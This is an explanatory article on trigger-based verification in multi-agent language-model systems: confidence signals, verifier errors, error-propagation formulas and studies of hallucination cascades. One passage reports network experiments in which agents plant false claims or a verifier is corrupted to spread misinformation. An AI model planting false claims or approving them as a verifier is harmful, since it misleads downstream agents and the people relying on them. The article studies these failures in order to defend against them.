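# Trigger-based verification in language-model reasoning: when to call a verifier, and how unchecked errors spread between agents

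## What is trigger-based verification, and what is it meant to prevent?

Trigger-based verification is a way of catching errors in systems where several language models work together. It calls a checker only when a measurable signal, such as low confidence or disagreement between answers, suggests that a result may be wrong. The aim is to keep early mistakes from carrying into later steps, since each model passes its results to the next. The method doesn't check every result because each check costs money and takes time, and a poor check can spoil a correct result.

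In an invented example, a city council wants a short report on its bus fleet. A research agent opens the transport department's annual table but swaps two digits, reporting 4,200 electric buses instead of 2,400. An analysis agent divides 4,200 by the correct fleet total of 6,000 and gets 70%. A report agent then writes that 70% of the city's buses are electric, when the true share is 40%. The second and third agents made no mistakes of their own, but neither opened the table.

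An *agent* here is a language model with a role and sometimes tools, whose output other parts of the system use. A *message* is anything one agent passes to another, including intermediate claims, so "4,200 electric buses" and "70%" are both messages. The figure 4,200 is a *hallucination*, a fluent statement that is false or unsupported by the evidence.

That definition joins two usages. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses "hallucination" for "plausible yet incorrect statements" that a model produces when it guesses instead of admitting uncertainty. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) recounts that research on automatic summaries instead counted a passage as a hallucination if the source document did not support it, even if the passage happened to be true. The difference matters for checking. If the table had no entry for electric buses and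 the research agent supplied 2,400 from its training, the report would be correct, but nobody could confirm the figure from the table.

A *verifier* is a model, program or person that judges whether a message is correct. The *trigger* is the rule that determines, from a signal, whether to call the verifier, and the *threshold* is the value of the signal at which the trigger fires. Suppose the research agent attaches a confidence of 0.62 to its bus figure, and the trigger fires below 0.80. The system holds the message back, the verifier opens the table and returns 2,400, and the analysis agent computes 40%.

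A working design of this kind appears in *LipoAgent* (2026), a system of language-model agents that predicts the toxicity and efficiency of lipids. Its predictor agent spreads probability over ten efficiency classes, and the system computes a confidence from the entropy H of that spread, a measure of how widely the probability is scattered:

confidence = 1 − H / log 10

If all the probability is on one class, H is zero and the confidence is 1. The confidence is 0 if the probability is spread evenly over all ten classes, and about 0.70 if it is split evenly between two. Predictions with confidence above the threshold skip verification. The rest go to a verifier agent, which checks whether the predictor's written reasoning fits its score and sends back corrective feedback if it does not. Because the verifier checks only this fit, a wrong score with matching reasoning would pass.

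### Never, always, or on a signal

With no checking, the bus report uses no verifier calls but goes out with the wrong share. Checking every message takes three verifier calls for one sentence of output, and the first call stops the error if the verifier reads the table. If the verifier is called only when confidence is below 0.80, the research agent's confidence of 0.62 triggers one call, which stops the error under the same condition. But if the agent had given its figure a confidence of 0.93, there would have been no call, and the council would have received the same false sentence as with no checking.

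That last case is an *untriggered error*, a wrong message that goes unchecked because the trigger did not fire. A *verifier miss* is a wrong message that the verifier checks and accepts as correct, for instance because it consults a news article with the same wrong figure. A *harmful flip* is a check that turns a correct answer into a wrong one. For example, the research agent correctly reports 2,400, the trigger fires, and the verifier changes the figure to 4,200. If the verifier instead confirms 2,400, the check has only wasted time and money.

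Raising the confidence threshold makes the trigger fire more often, which leaves fewer errors unchecked but sends more correct messages to the verifier, which may make some of them wrong. In an invented example, a system produces 200 messages, 20 of them wrong. Of the messages it checks, the verifier catches three in four of the wrong ones and makes one in twenty of the correct ones wrong. The trigger fires on 56 messages, 16 of them wrong.

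| Policy | Checks | Checks on correct messages | Wrong messages left unchecked | Verifier misses | Harmful flips | Wrong messages passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Check every message | 200 | 180 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Check on a signal | 56 | 40 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |

Here checking every message leaves more wrong messages than checking only 56, because the verifier then checks 180 correct messages and makes nine of them wrong. But a verifier with the same misses and no flips would leave five wrong messages if it checked everything and eight if it checked only the messages that fired the trigger. The table's figures also depend on the assumption that the verifier performs equally well on messages that fire the trigger and messages that don't. This is doubtful, because a question that makes the research agent unsure may well be hard for the verifier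 too.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the chance that a wrong output gets through as Pr(W) × Pr(V | W), where W is a wrong output and V is acceptance. A trigger splits the second factor in two:

Pr(V | W) = Pr(no trigger | W) + Pr(trigger | W) × Pr(verifier passes it | W, trigger)

In the invented system, the share of errors that survive is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. One message in ten is wrong, so the four untriggered errors and the four misses make up 4% of all messages. The two flips are additional errors, not counted here because those messages started out correct. A better verifier can reduce the second term to zero, but the first term depends only on the trigger, which determines how many wrong messages go unchecked.

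*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a more formal version with two thresholds. A "weak" check that uses few resources scores each response between 0 and 1. The system accepts high scores, rejects low ones, and sends those in between to a more resource-intensive "strong" check, such as human inspection. The paper defines the rate of incorrect acceptance as the share of wrong responses that the system accepts without the strong check, which would be 4 out of 20 in the invented system. The lower threshold saves the system from running the strong check on responses that are almost certainly wrong, but it adds an error that a single threshold avoids, incorrect rejection, in which the system rejects a correct response without the strong check.

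This scheme doesn't account for verifier misses or harmful flips, because Kiyani and colleagues define correctness as whatever the strong check returns. That definition is reasonable when the strong check is an exact test, but it is much too generous when the check is a second language model reading about buses.

### What a confidence score has to get right

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) defines a confidence score as calibrated if a fraction p of all predictions made with confidence p are correct. For example, if 100 messages each have a confidence of 0.80, the score is calibrated at that value if 80 of them are correct. If only 60 are correct, the agent is overconfident, and a system that accepts all 100 without verification passes on 40 errors instead of the 20 its operator expects.

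Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score can still be useless to a trigger. Suppose the research agent sends 100 messages, 80 of them correct, and gives each a confidence of 0.80. The score is perfectly calibrated, but a trigger that checks messages below a threshold would check none of them at 0.75 and all of them at 0.85. Kiyani et al. and Lin et al. both make this point about constant scores.

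The constant score lacks *sharpness*, which Kiyani and colleagues describe as how often a score lies near 0 or 1. Suppose a second scorer gives 0.95 to 80 of the same messages and 0.20 to the other 20. It is also calibrated if 76 of the first group and 4 of the second are correct, which again makes 80. With this scorer, a threshold of 0.50 sends only the 20 low-scoring messages to the verifier, and these include 16 of the 20 wrong ones. Sharpness is useful only if the scores also track correctness, since an agent that gives every message 0.99 has very sharp scores even when many of its messages are wrong.

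A trigger can still work with poorly calibrated confidence scores as long as wrong messages tend to score lower than correct ones, because the operator can move the threshold to wherever the two groups separate. But the operator can no longer read a score as the probability that a message is correct, and any rule that calculates the threshold from the resources a check uses and the harm an error does needs that probability.

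### Who or what does the checking

The easiest verifier to set up is the same model checking its own work. *Grading the Graders* (2026), which ranks verifiers by what their verdicts are based on, puts one such method, SelfCheck, at its lowest level. In SelfCheck, the model regenerates its work and compares the two versions without any outside resource. Agreement shows only that the model is consistent. If the layout of the table led the research agent to 4,200 the first time, it may well do so again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also warns that a model tends to judge its own output leniently, and advises builders to keep "the maker and the checker" separate.

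Checking with a different model adds at least one call, and a larger model uses more compute per call. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the second model helps only if its errors differ from the worker's. It adds most when it reads evidence that the worker did not use. A strong model that sees only the sentence about 4,200 buses has almost no basis for checking it, since the figure is plausible for a fleet of 6,000. Agreement between models does not prove that a claim is correct. Krishnamaneni (2026) notes in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* that agents can agree because they relied on the same flawed evidence, which is one source of correlated errors.

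Programs are a different kind of verifier. In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) distinguish a "gate", a fixed rule in ordinary code that costs nothing per use, from a "judge", a model that answers questions no gate can settle. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls compilers and test suites the gold standard because persuasive text cannot turn a failed test into a passed one. But as Afoud and Wu point out, a gate also passes any error its rule does not cover. For example, a rule that electric buses cannot outnumber all buses accepts an incorrect count of 4,200 electric buses out of 6,000. A Python interpreter that recomputes the share correctly confirms that it is 70%, but does not detect that the count is wrong.

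A search tool could do better here by fetching the table, but the result is only as reliable as the page it finds. *Grading the Graders* is therefore more cautious about tools and calls the results of interpreters and search engines "silver ground truth", a reference weaker than a gold standard.

Human verifiers cost the most. They can bring context and knowledge of the field that isn't in the prompt, which is why Kiyani and colleagues count human inspection as strong verification. A transport officer would probably question "seven in ten" without opening any table. But an officer who has to approve every message in every report becomes a bottleneck, and people also miss errors when they are tired.

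Afoud and Wu use "verification" only for verdicts that come from a component other than the author of the work and that the system enforces. Asking the same model again in the same conversation does not meet this definition, though common usage is looser. The second condition, enforcement, is the more practical one. If the verifier's finding reaches the research agent only as advice, the agent can ignore it and still send 4,200 to the analysis agent.

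### Where the idea comes from

The idea is much older than language models. In classification with a reject option, a model either predicts a label or abstains when it is likely to be wrong. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the field to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970. Its parts correspond closely to those of trigger-based verification. A predictor produces the answer, a confidence function scores it, and a rejector compares the score with a threshold. The paper also distinguishes two reasons to abstain. In ambiguity rejection, the model cannot recover the right answer from the information it has, as when the transport table lists two different counts of electric buses. In novelty rejection, the input is unlike anything in the training data, such as a scanned ledger in an unfamiliar format. A trigger that uses only the agent's confidence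 can miss the second kind, because a model's confidence can stay high when it is wrong about unfamiliar material.

Rejection theory doesn't specify what happens to a case after the model abstains. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) addresses this with *learning to defer*, in which the model can output PASS and an outside decision-maker then settles the case. Whether the model should pass depends on the decision-maker's strengths as well as the model's uncertainty. In the paper's example, a model that detects melanoma is poor at recognizing the non-pigmented form. If the doctor who receives those cases is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. The older reject option is the special case in which the decision-maker has the same expected loss on every example.

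Kiyani and colleagues place their scheme in this line of work, treating the strong check as the expert to whom the system defers. In the bus report, therefore, 0.62 alone is not a reason to call the verifier. If the only verifier available is a model that cannot open the table, calling it is as likely to introduce an error in the figure as to fix one.

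## How does a false claim travel through a chain of agents?

A false claim that no check stops travels as ordinary text. When the research agent reports 4,200 electric buses, the system copies that message into the analysis agent's *context*, the text that a language model reads before it writes. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, write the output of agent number i as

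output i = Mᵢ(prompt + output 1 + … + output i−1)

where Mᵢ is the agent's model and the plus signs join the texts end to end. Nothing in this formula separates checked statements from unchecked ones. The city's request, a figure copied correctly from the table and a figure with two swapped digits all enter as the same kind of input.

Many systems pass on only part of the history, so the claim also loses its hedges and its source. Suppose the research agent had written that the table "seems to give 4,200 electric buses, but the row is hard to read". The analysis agent needs a number for its division, so it takes 4,200 and returns "70% of the fleet is electric". The report agent sees neither the doubt nor the table. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as compression. Agents that divide up a task must condense their findings into messages,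 which loses detail. The paper's coordination metrics, such as message counts, overlap between agents and extra turns, don't measure how often a hedge disappears.

Each agent then builds on the claim. The 70% figure is a second false claim, and the report agent might add a third, that the city needs overnight charging for 4,200 buses. These later claims can be harder to catch than the first because the steps that produced them were correct.

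Repetition can also make a claim look better supported than it is. By the time a fourth agent reads the file, three messages describe a mostly electric fleet, and all three go back to one misread row. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, models the probability that one agent adopts another's claim as

P(adopt) = σ(β₁c − β₂D + β₃S)

Here σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, c is the sender's confidence, D is how far the two agents' outputs differ in meaning, S reflects their positions in the network, and the β terms are weights. Once an agent has accepted the bus figure from one neighbor, its output differs less from that of the next neighbor that repeats the figure, so D falls and adoption becomes more likely. This is a modeling assumption, and Jamshidi's own measurements give it only limited support.

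### Snowballing inside a single model

In an early study of the effect, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues used one model instead of a chain. They tested whether a model that has given a wrong answer then defends it with claims it would reject if asked about them separately. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions. In the first, they asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and every number was. In the second, they asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and none had. In the third, they listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked about a route that did not exist.

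These questions take several steps of reasoning, but the models almost always answered before doing any. GPT-3.5 opened with "yes" or "no" 98.4% of the time and GPT-4 95.7% of the time. The explanation then had to fit the answer already given. For example, GPT-4 said that 9,677 is not prime and gave 13 and 745 as its factors. When the researchers asked in a new session whether 13 divides 9,677, GPT-4 said no. Zhang and colleagues call a false claim like this factorization a *snowballed hallucination*.

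GPT-3.5 answered 39.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 only 16.6%. In separate sessions, GPT-3.5 recognized 67.4% of its false supporting claims as false, and GPT-4 recognized 87.0%. Both pairs of figures need caution because every question within a set had the same correct answer. A model that tends to answer "no" would fail the prime-number set and then look very good at rejecting its own factors, since every proposed factor of a prime is wrong.

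Asking the models to think step by step removed all errors on the senator questions and cut the error rate to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. But 94.9% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers still contained a snowballed claim. In one flight problem, GPT-3.5 listed three departures from a city that had two, then routed the passenger onto the extra flight.

Both models are long out of date, and the study had no second agent, so applying its findings to chains is an inference. The most relevant finding is that, in a separate session, the models could often reject a false claim when they could not see the answer it supported. This suggests giving a verifier the claim and the evidence without the reasoning behind the claim. An agent further down a chain usually gets a conclusion and its justification instead, with little of the evidence.

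### How the errors add up

Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, reduce a chain to one equation. Let m be the share of messages that are corrupted at some point in the chain, g the probability that an agent makes a new error, and r the probability that a check catches an error in the agent's input. The next message can be corrupted in two ways. The agent may make a new error, with probability g. Or it makes none, but its input was already corrupted and the check missed it, which has probability (1 − g)(1 − r)m. Adding the two gives

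next m = g + (1 − g)(1 − r)m

The share stops changing when the next m equals the current one. Solving for that value gives

m* = g / (g + r − gr)

If agents make new errors 5% of the time and checks catch half of the inherited ones, m* is 0.05 / 0.525, or about 9.5%. With no checks, r is zero and the formula gives 100%, because errors never leave the chain and each further agent may add one. With perfect checks, m* is still 5%, because in this model a check catches only inherited errors, not those the agent has just made.

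A chain may take many steps to approach its long-run value, though. This table applies the equation to chains that start from a correct input, with g set to 0.05.

| Agents in the chain | Corrupted, no checks | Corrupted, r = 0.1 | Corrupted, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 12.9% | 8.5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 18.7% | 9.3% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 27.3% | 9.5% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 33.0% | 9.5% |
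| No limit | 100% | 34.5% | 9.5% |

A three-agent chain like the bus report is far below 100%, even with no checks. Anand and Singh also warn that the limit describes a steady state, not the accuracy of a finite task.

In a triggered system, r is the chance that the trigger fires on an inherited error multiplied by the chance that the verifier then catches it. If the trigger fires on 80% of errors and the verifier catches 75% of those, as in the invented 200-message system, r is 0.6 and the long-run share is 8.1%. But inherited errors may set off a confidence trigger less often than new ones do, since the analysis agent has little reason to be unsure of a division it did correctly. If the trigger fires on only 20% of inherited errors, r drops to 0.15 and the long-run share rises to 26%.

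The equation also shows that the same chain can reduce or increase errors, depending on the first agent's error rate. With g still at 0.05 and r at 0.5, if the first agent is wrong 30% of the time, the error rate falls to 19.3% after the second agent and 14.1% after the third. If the first agent is wrong only 2% of the time, the rate rises to 6.0% and then 7.8%. Both chains approach 9.5%. A drop in errors between the first agent and the last therefore doesn't prove that passing messages on is safe, because the first agent's error rate may have been above the level at which the chain settles.

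All of this depends on the strong assumptions that a message is either entirely fine or corrupted, that g and r stay the same along the chain, and that new errors are independent of missed ones. It also assumes that agents never notice an inherited error by themselves and that checks never cause harmful flips. Anand and Singh leave out agents that share mistakes because they share a model, and false messages that someone plants on purpose.

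The main part of Anand and Singh's paper relaxes one assumption by letting a check get worse without anyone noticing, for instance when a test program has the same fault as the tool it tests. If r fell from 0.5 to 0.1 this way, the long-run share would rise from 9.5% to 34.5%. They compared the formula with simulations in 72 settings, and the largest gap was 0.0029. But the simulations ran the same equation, so the match confirms their algebra and is not evidence about real agents.

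### An experiment in which errors shrank

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues tested real models and found that hallucination decreased as answers passed along the chain. They ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. The questions covered ten topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent read the original prompt and all earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer. The researchers split the 1,250 answers into single claims and gave each answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1. The score combines the claims' similarity to a list of verified facts with a language model's judgment.

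In three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, and factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769. In two-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.413 to 0.345.

Hallucination and accuracy could both go down because they are measured differently. The similarity part of the score penalizes any claim that is far from the reference list, even a true one, so an agent can improve its score by cutting a correct but unusual detail. Jamshidi and colleagues suggest that later agents drop valid details and replace specific statements with safer ones. The score may also be poor at catching errors like the one in the bus report, because a sentence with 4,200 in it is worded almost exactly like one with 2,400.

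They also matched claims between consecutive agents to see what became of each one.

| What happened to the claim | Agent 1 to agent 2 | Agent 2 to agent 3 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% | 35.2% |
| False claim preserved | 24.7% | 17.9% | 21.3% |
| False claim weakened | 18.5% | 20.4% | 19.4% |
| Claim deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% | 11.4% |
| False claim amplified | 8.9% | 5.6% | 7.3% |
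| True claim spoiled or needlessly removed | 3.4% | 4.1% | 3.8% |
| Claim transformed | 2.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

Corrections outnumber amplifications by almost five to one. About one transition in five passed on a false claim unchanged, and 3.8% damaged a true claim, which is similar to a harmful flip but with no verifier involved. The percentages can't be shares of all claims, because the table has no row for true claims that stayed true. The paper also doesn't give the number of claims they are based on.

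A bigger problem is that each position in the chain seems to have had its own model. GPT-5.3's average score over the whole study is 0.417564, exactly the average for all first agents. LLaMA's is 0.272413, exactly the average for third agents. The models' averages also combine to give the overall average, to the last digit, if GPT-5.3 wrote 500 answers, DeepSeek-V3 500 and LLaMA 250, which are the counts a fixed order would produce. If the main runs always went from GPT-5.3 to DeepSeek-V3 to LLaMA, scores could fall along the chain simply because LLaMA's answers score lower than GPT-5.3's.

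A smaller comparison of all six possible orders helps separate the two explanations. The final score was 0.263 or 0.271 when LLaMA went last, 0.286 or 0.304 when DeepSeek-V3 did, and 0.326 or 0.338 when GPT-5.3 did, so the choice of the last model clearly matters. But GPT-5.3 still scored 0.08 to 0.09 lower when it went last than it did on average when it went first, a bit more than half of the 0.15 drop in the main three-agent runs. So reading two earlier answers probably did help.

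This is only a partial test, because the comparison gives final scores but no starting scores for LLaMA or DeepSeek-V3, so it can't show whether LLaMA's answers got worse when GPT-5.3 rewrote them. Jamshidi and colleagues think something like this happened in the chain from LLaMA through GPT-5.3 to DeepSeek-V3, where they say later rewriting increased hallucination. That would fit the arithmetic above, in which a good first agent's answers have more room to get worse. The orders that ended with GPT-5.3 also had the highest factual accuracy, at 0.789 and 0.791, so ranking by accuracy instead nearly reverses the result.

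For a single model that looks up documents before answering, one table in the paper gives a hallucination score of 0.333 and an accuracy of 0.798, while another gives 0.352 and 0.815. The paper does not explain the difference. Either way, it is more accurate than the three-agent chain (0.769), as is a single agent with no documents (0.792). An operator who cares mainly about correct answers would have done better with one agent.

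The most direct way to test a case like the bus report would be to insert a known false claim into the first agent's answer and follow it down the chain. The paper lists such runs in its design, along with chains of five and seven agents, but reports no results for either. Its evidence therefore comes from errors the models happened to make on general-knowledge questions that each agent could have answered alone.

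### Experiments in which errors grew

Jamshidi's *Collective Hallucination* reports that errors grew as agents shared answers across a network, rather than down a chain. Six agents built on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max answered 1,317 questions, most of them from a test that tends to elicit common misconceptions. Over five rounds, each agent read its neighbors' previous answers and answered again. The amplification factor is the hallucination rate in the last round divided by the rate in the first, so a value above 1 means the rate rose.

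The factor was 1.18 when the agents formed a ring, 1.37 when every agent could read every other, and 1.45 in a "scale-free" network, where a few hubs have most of the links. Jamshidi also estimates a reproduction number, a term from epidemiology that here means the expected number of further false contributions that one false claim produces. It was 0.86 in the ring, where a false claim would die out. It was 1.13 in the fully connected network and 1.21 in the scale-free one, where a false claim would keep spreading. Hubs increase the spread because they take in claims from many agents and send them on to many others.

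All of these network results come from runs under attack, with planted false claims or a corrupted verifier. Without an attack, the amplification factor was 0.94 in one table and 1.00 in another, so the agents' ordinary mistakes did not multiply. Under attack, hallucination rose with group size, from 0.094 with three agents to 0.157 with twelve. It also rose with the number of discussion rounds, from 0.082 after one round to 0.161 after ten. Those runs were probably under attack too, since their five-round results are identical to results the paper elsewhere describes as adversarial.

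Between the first and second rounds, the agents' confidence in false claims fell from 0.660 to 0.540 when one agent planted them, and from 0.417 to 0.306 when two agents planted them together. It rose only when the verifier was corrupt, from 0.600 to 0.644. Two rounds are not many, but the results suggest that repetition alone did less to make false claims credible than a verifier that approved them.

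The size of the amplification is uncertain because the paper's figures disagree. With a corrupt verifier, hallucination rises from 0.089 to 0.164 in the round-by-round table, a factor of 1.84, but the paper states a factor of 1.45. For the other two attacks, the table similarly gives a larger factor than the stated one. The undefended group finished at 0.118, below the 0.131 that Jamshidi reports for a single agent, so growth over the rounds doesn't mean the group ended up worse than one model.

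The best-known large figures for error amplification come from Kim and colleagues, who compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They report that "independent" teams amplify errors 17.2 times, and teams with a central coordinator 4.4 times. Both figures are estimates of the extra computation that coordination failures cause, based on the length of the agents' execution records, and not counts of false claims. Agents in an independent team don't exchange messages, and a final step only joins their outputs, so the 17.2 cannot describe a claim passing from one agent to the next.

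The plain failure rates differ much less. Single agents succeeded on 46.6% of tasks on average and independent teams on 37.0%, so the teams failed 1.18 times as often. Kim and colleagues put this ratio at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. They also found that the larger amplification measure did not help predict performance after they accounted for other team features, such as efficiency (p = 0.658).

Failure rates varied far more with the kind of task. These are the averages for single agents and for teams with a central coordinator, calculated from the success rates in the paper.

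| Test | Single agent fails | Coordinated team fails |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 65.1% | 36.9% |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 68.2% | 68.1% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 47.8% | 49.4% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 65.6% | 72.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 43.2% | 71.8% |

The software and command-line rows use only 20 tasks per configuration, so their small differences mean little. The financial and planning tasks, at the two extremes, are more informative. In the financial tasks, separate agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time, and the coordinator could combine their findings. In the planning tasks, each move depended on the one before, and the team spent its fixed budget on messages about steps that a single agent just carried out. Neither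 result isolates the effect of false claims, because a team can fail at planning by running out of budget without passing on a wrong fact.

Kim and colleagues sort failures by cause, drawing on the taxonomy of 14 failure modes in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025). The errors fall into three groups: faulty specifications, misalignment between agents, and failures of verification. The bus report belongs mostly in the last group, because the agents had a clear task and understood one another, but none of them checked the table again.

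### What makes a chain correct or amplify errors

Whether a false claim spreads probably depends most on what each agent can see besides the message. In *Hallucination Cascade*, every agent had the original question and could compare earlier answers with what it had learned in training. The next model would probably have learned a good deal that contradicts a claim that plants give off carbon dioxide during photosynthesis, but not much that contradicts a wrong count of one city's electric buses. Consistent with this, the average hallucination score was lower for photosynthesis (0.265) than for the Roman Empire (0.473), though these averages cover all agents in the chain and do not measure correction separately.

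The difference in the agents' tasks may also help explain the different results. Agents in that study had to improve an answer, so changing an earlier claim was part of the job. The analysis agent's job is to divide one number by another, which it can do correctly without checking where the numbers came from. No experiment described here compares the two kinds of task directly, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

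Stronger models may not solve the problem. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on safety and fairness in systems of interacting agents, large models reach near-total consensus with almost no correction of errors, while small models stay more independent. The paper suggests this is because capable models write more persuasive justifications, which make later agents more likely to defer. That finding is hard to reconcile with the many corrections that Jamshidi and colleagues counted. Kim and colleagues also found that more capable models did better in every kind of team.

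The recursion offers one way to reconcile them, if r also covers the errors that agents correct unprompted. Suppose a weaker model has g at 0.05 and r at 0.5, while a stronger one makes fewer new errors, with g at 0.02, but defers so much that r is only 0.1. After three agents, 5.3% of messages are corrupted with the stronger model and 8.5% with the weaker one. From the seventh agent on, the stronger model's rate is higher, and in the long run it reaches 16.9% against 9.5%. These values are invented, but they show how a stronger model could improve short chains and still make long ones worse.

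The bus report has almost all the conditions that help an error survive, and the analysis agent's own confidence would hardly reveal it. The useful signal is the 0.62 confidence that the research agent attached to its count, and the system loses that signal if it passes on only the count.

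## How well does a model's confidence show which messages need checking?

The research agent's confidence of 0.62 could come from several calculations, and the choice of calculation can determine whether a check happens.

A language model writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on the text before it. Suppose the research agent writes "4,200 electric buses" as five tokens with probabilities 0.62, 0.99, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.99, so that nearly all the doubt is about the first digit. An operator can turn these into one score in three simple ways, usually through logarithms:

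sum = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ

average = sum / n

minimum = the smallest log pᵢ

Converted back to probabilities, the sum is 0.58, the average 0.90 and the minimum 0.62. With a threshold of 0.80, the average triggers no check, because four easy tokens keep it high despite one doubtful digit. The sum can trigger unnecessary checks on long messages, because every extra token lowers it. A sentence of 30 tokens, each with a probability of 0.98, scores 0.55 even though no single token is very uncertain. The minimum avoids both problems, but one unusual word can trigger a check, so it works best when applied only to the tokens that contain the answer.

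All three scores take almost no extra computation, because the model computes the probabilities anyway. But the operator needs access to those probabilities, and some services return only text. The scores also combine uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. If a model splits its probability between "electric" and "battery-powered", its score drops even if it gives the count a high probability.

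To get a *stated confidence*, the system asks the agent how sure it is, and the agent writes a number such as "0.9". This needs only text and adds a line of output, but Lin and colleagues report that models tend to give high, round numbers, which depend on how the system asks.

A model can also judge its own answer in a second, short call. The system shows it the question and the proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and compares the raw scores ℓ that the model gives to "True" and "False" as its next token:

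P(True) = σ(ℓ_True − ℓ_False)

Here σ again converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If "True" leads by 0.5, the confidence is 0.62.

The last kind of signal comes from a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. The simplest probe computes σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations and the operator fits w and b on answers already marked right or wrong. Lin and colleagues found no study of whether a probe trained on factual questions also works on an agent's actions in a long task with tools.

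| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost per message |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, average or minimum token probability | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | Text only | One line of output |
| The model's judgment of its own answer | Token probabilities | One short call |
| Probe on internal activations | The model's internals, plus marked answers for training | Almost none |

A trained predictor can also combine several signals without reading activations. In *VeriLA*, Sung, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained one on 26 features of each agent's output, including token probabilities, stated confidence, agreement between repeated answers, and another model's scores on human-written criteria. With GPT-4o agents on arithmetic, counting and date problems, it predicted whether an agent had failed with 88% average accuracy. But on the word problems, the three annotators agreed on only 973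 of 1,975 subtasks, and the researchers dropped the rest, so the predictor learned from cases that people found easy to judge.

### Testing a signal

The usual measure of a confidence signal is *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect signal scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than right ones.

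*Expected calibration error* measures how far confidence is from actual accuracy. The tester groups messages by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose an agent gives 60 messages a confidence of 0.90 and 48 are correct. Accuracy is 0.80, so the gap is 0.10. It gives another 40 a confidence of 0.60 and 26 are correct. Accuracy is 0.65, so the gap is 0.05. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

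A trigger depends most directly on a third number, the share of errors that go untriggered, and AUROC doesn't determine it. In the invented system, 20 of the 200 messages are wrong, and two different confidence signals could both have an AUROC of 0.85. With signal A, 14 wrong messages have lower confidence than every correct one, and the other six rank in the middle of the correct ones. With signal B, all 20 wrong messages rank above the 27 least confident correct messages and below the other 153.

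| Messages checked, least confident first | Untriggered errors, signal A | Untriggered errors, signal B |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 6 | 20 |
| 47 | 6 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 |

Signal A is better for an operator who can run only 14 checks. But it leaves six errors (30%) unchecked until the operator has run more than 100 checks, because those six messages look like ordinary correct ones. A published AUROC doesn't distinguish the two cases.

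A signal can also get a high AUROC mostly by measuring output length. Lin and colleagues warn that long outputs tend to have lower summed probabilities and may also contain more errors. They recommend comparing the signal with a predictor that uses only the length so far.

### Asking the model to check its own answer

Self-checking requires an extra call, so it should work better than the signals already available with the answer. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested whether it does on five small open models with between 1.1 and 8 billion parameters. The multiple-choice questions came from ARC-Challenge, which covers hard science problems, and TruthfulQA, which invites common misconceptions.

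Phalod scored each answer option by its average token log-probability, rather than having the models write answers, and took the highest-scoring option as the model's answer. Phalod then converted the scores into shares that add up to 1 and used the chosen answer's share as the first baseline. The second baseline was calculated the same way from summed log-probabilities. For the self-check, Phalod asked the same model whether the answer chosen by average log-probability was correct, and computed P(True).

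These are the AUROC values with the standard wording of the self-check.

| Model | ARC: average | ARC: sum | ARC: self-check | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: sum | TruthfulQA: self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
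| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

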